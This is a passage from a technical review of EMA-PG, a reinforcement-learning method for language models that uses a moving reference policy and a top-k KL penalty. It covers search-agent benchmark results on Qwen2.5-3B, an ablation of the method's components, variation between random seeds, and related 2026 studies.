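The larger gains came from training Qwen2.5-3B to use a search engine while it reasons. The model writes a query, receives the retrieved text and continues. Training applied only to the tokens the model wrote, not to the retrieved text. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and five other datasets were used to test the model on questions from outside those two.

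The table gives results, in percent, from the paper's original version. Three of the seven datasets contain general questions, and the other four contain multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts.

| Training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | General, average | Multi-hop, average | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 29.7 | 27.4 | 47.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |
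| Moving reference | 34.5 | 27.7 | 51.2 | 22.5 | 34.8 |
| Moving reference, top-k forward KL | 42.5 | 38.5 | 50.9 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL | 44.1 | 40.1 | 52.6 | 33.4 | 41.6 |

The figures in the last row come from Zhang and Ba's ICML abstract. The November 2026 revision reports 45.8 percent on HotpotQA, 40.5 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and an average relative improvement of 35.6 percent over GRPO, which corresponds to an average score of about 42.3 percent.

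The method helped less when training started from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The average rose from 33.6 percent with GRPO to 37.0 percent with EMA-PG, and half of that gain came from one dataset, Bamboogle.

### Separating the two changes

The moving reference alone added 3.6 points to the search average, about a third of the total gain, and the top-k forward KL estimator added the rest. The split varies widely by type of question. On general questions, the moving reference supplied most of the improvement and the estimator added nothing. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the moving reference added 0.3 points and the estimator more than ten. The headline gains on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA therefore come mostly from how the penalty is computed rather than from the choice of reference.

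Even this split is uncertain, because no run in the comparison combines a fixed reference with top-k KL. A developer could skip the moving average if that run scored 41 percent, but a score of 33 percent would mean that the two changes depend on each other. In the revised version, the search run with top-k forward KL also used half the learning rate of the others, so part of the gain credited to the estimator could come from smaller updates.

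The 3.6 points are also within the range that chance can produce in this kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports nine GRPO runs, three for each of three reward designs. With the same limit on training steps, the average over seven benchmarks differed between seeds by 3.0 to 5.2 points. That study used a different setup, and Zhang and Ba's own runs may vary less. When they changed how the software clips and normalizes the updates, with top-k KL in place, six configurations all scored between 40.0 and 40.8 percent. The estimator's gain looks solid given either amount of variation, but repeated runs are needed to confirm the reference's gain on search.

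Zhang and Ba also ran WARP on the search task, where it reached only 10.6 percent, far below GRPO. They attribute the low score to its use of sequence-level KL instead of token-level KL. A moving reference doesn't make up for a penalty that suits the task badly, but the result is weak evidence of how well WARP works on the chat tasks it was designed for.

### Sensitivity to the settings

With top-k KL, both μ = 0.05 and μ = 0.1 worked well on the search task, in either direction of the KL. This narrow range doesn't show what happens when the reference trails the policy by a thousand steps or by only a few. Raising k from 0 to 16 and then to 32 improved the average each time.

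There is less evidence on β. Zhang and Ba report using 0.001 and say that training collapsed without a penalty when they updated all the model's weights. By contrast, some reasoning projects dropped the penalty altogether. As with WARP, a fair comparison would also need to test a fixed reference with weaker penalties, because cutting β to a third triples the distance at which the policy stops in the steady-state formula.

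The main results compare scores on the trained tasks and don't measure drift from the starting model or unrelated abilities. We therefore can't use higher accuracy after the same kind of training to calculate reward per unit of drift, or tell from the search scores whether the model became worse at programming or translation.

### Related results from 2026

Other work from the same year supports moving references only indirectly. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) combines a corrected KL objective, a limit on how strongly old samples count, and a reference updated repeatedly during training. Zhang et al. report gains of up to 6 points over DAPO on AIME 2024 and 2025. Like EMA-PG, the method pairs an updated reference with a more careful calculation of the penalty, so the gain doesn't show how much the updated reference contributed.

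Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) compared two reference policies in two-player games: a moving average of the policy's weights and a uniform reference, which chooses every move with equal probability. Their moving-average method, EMAgnet, produced strategies that were less exploitable by an ideal opponent in most of the games. Its gains were consistent in games with many moves that are always worse than some alternative. A uniform reference keeps pulling the policy back towards such moves, whereas an average of recent policies mostly avoids them. A language model's starting point is far better than random play, so a developer has more to lose by letting the reference move away from it.
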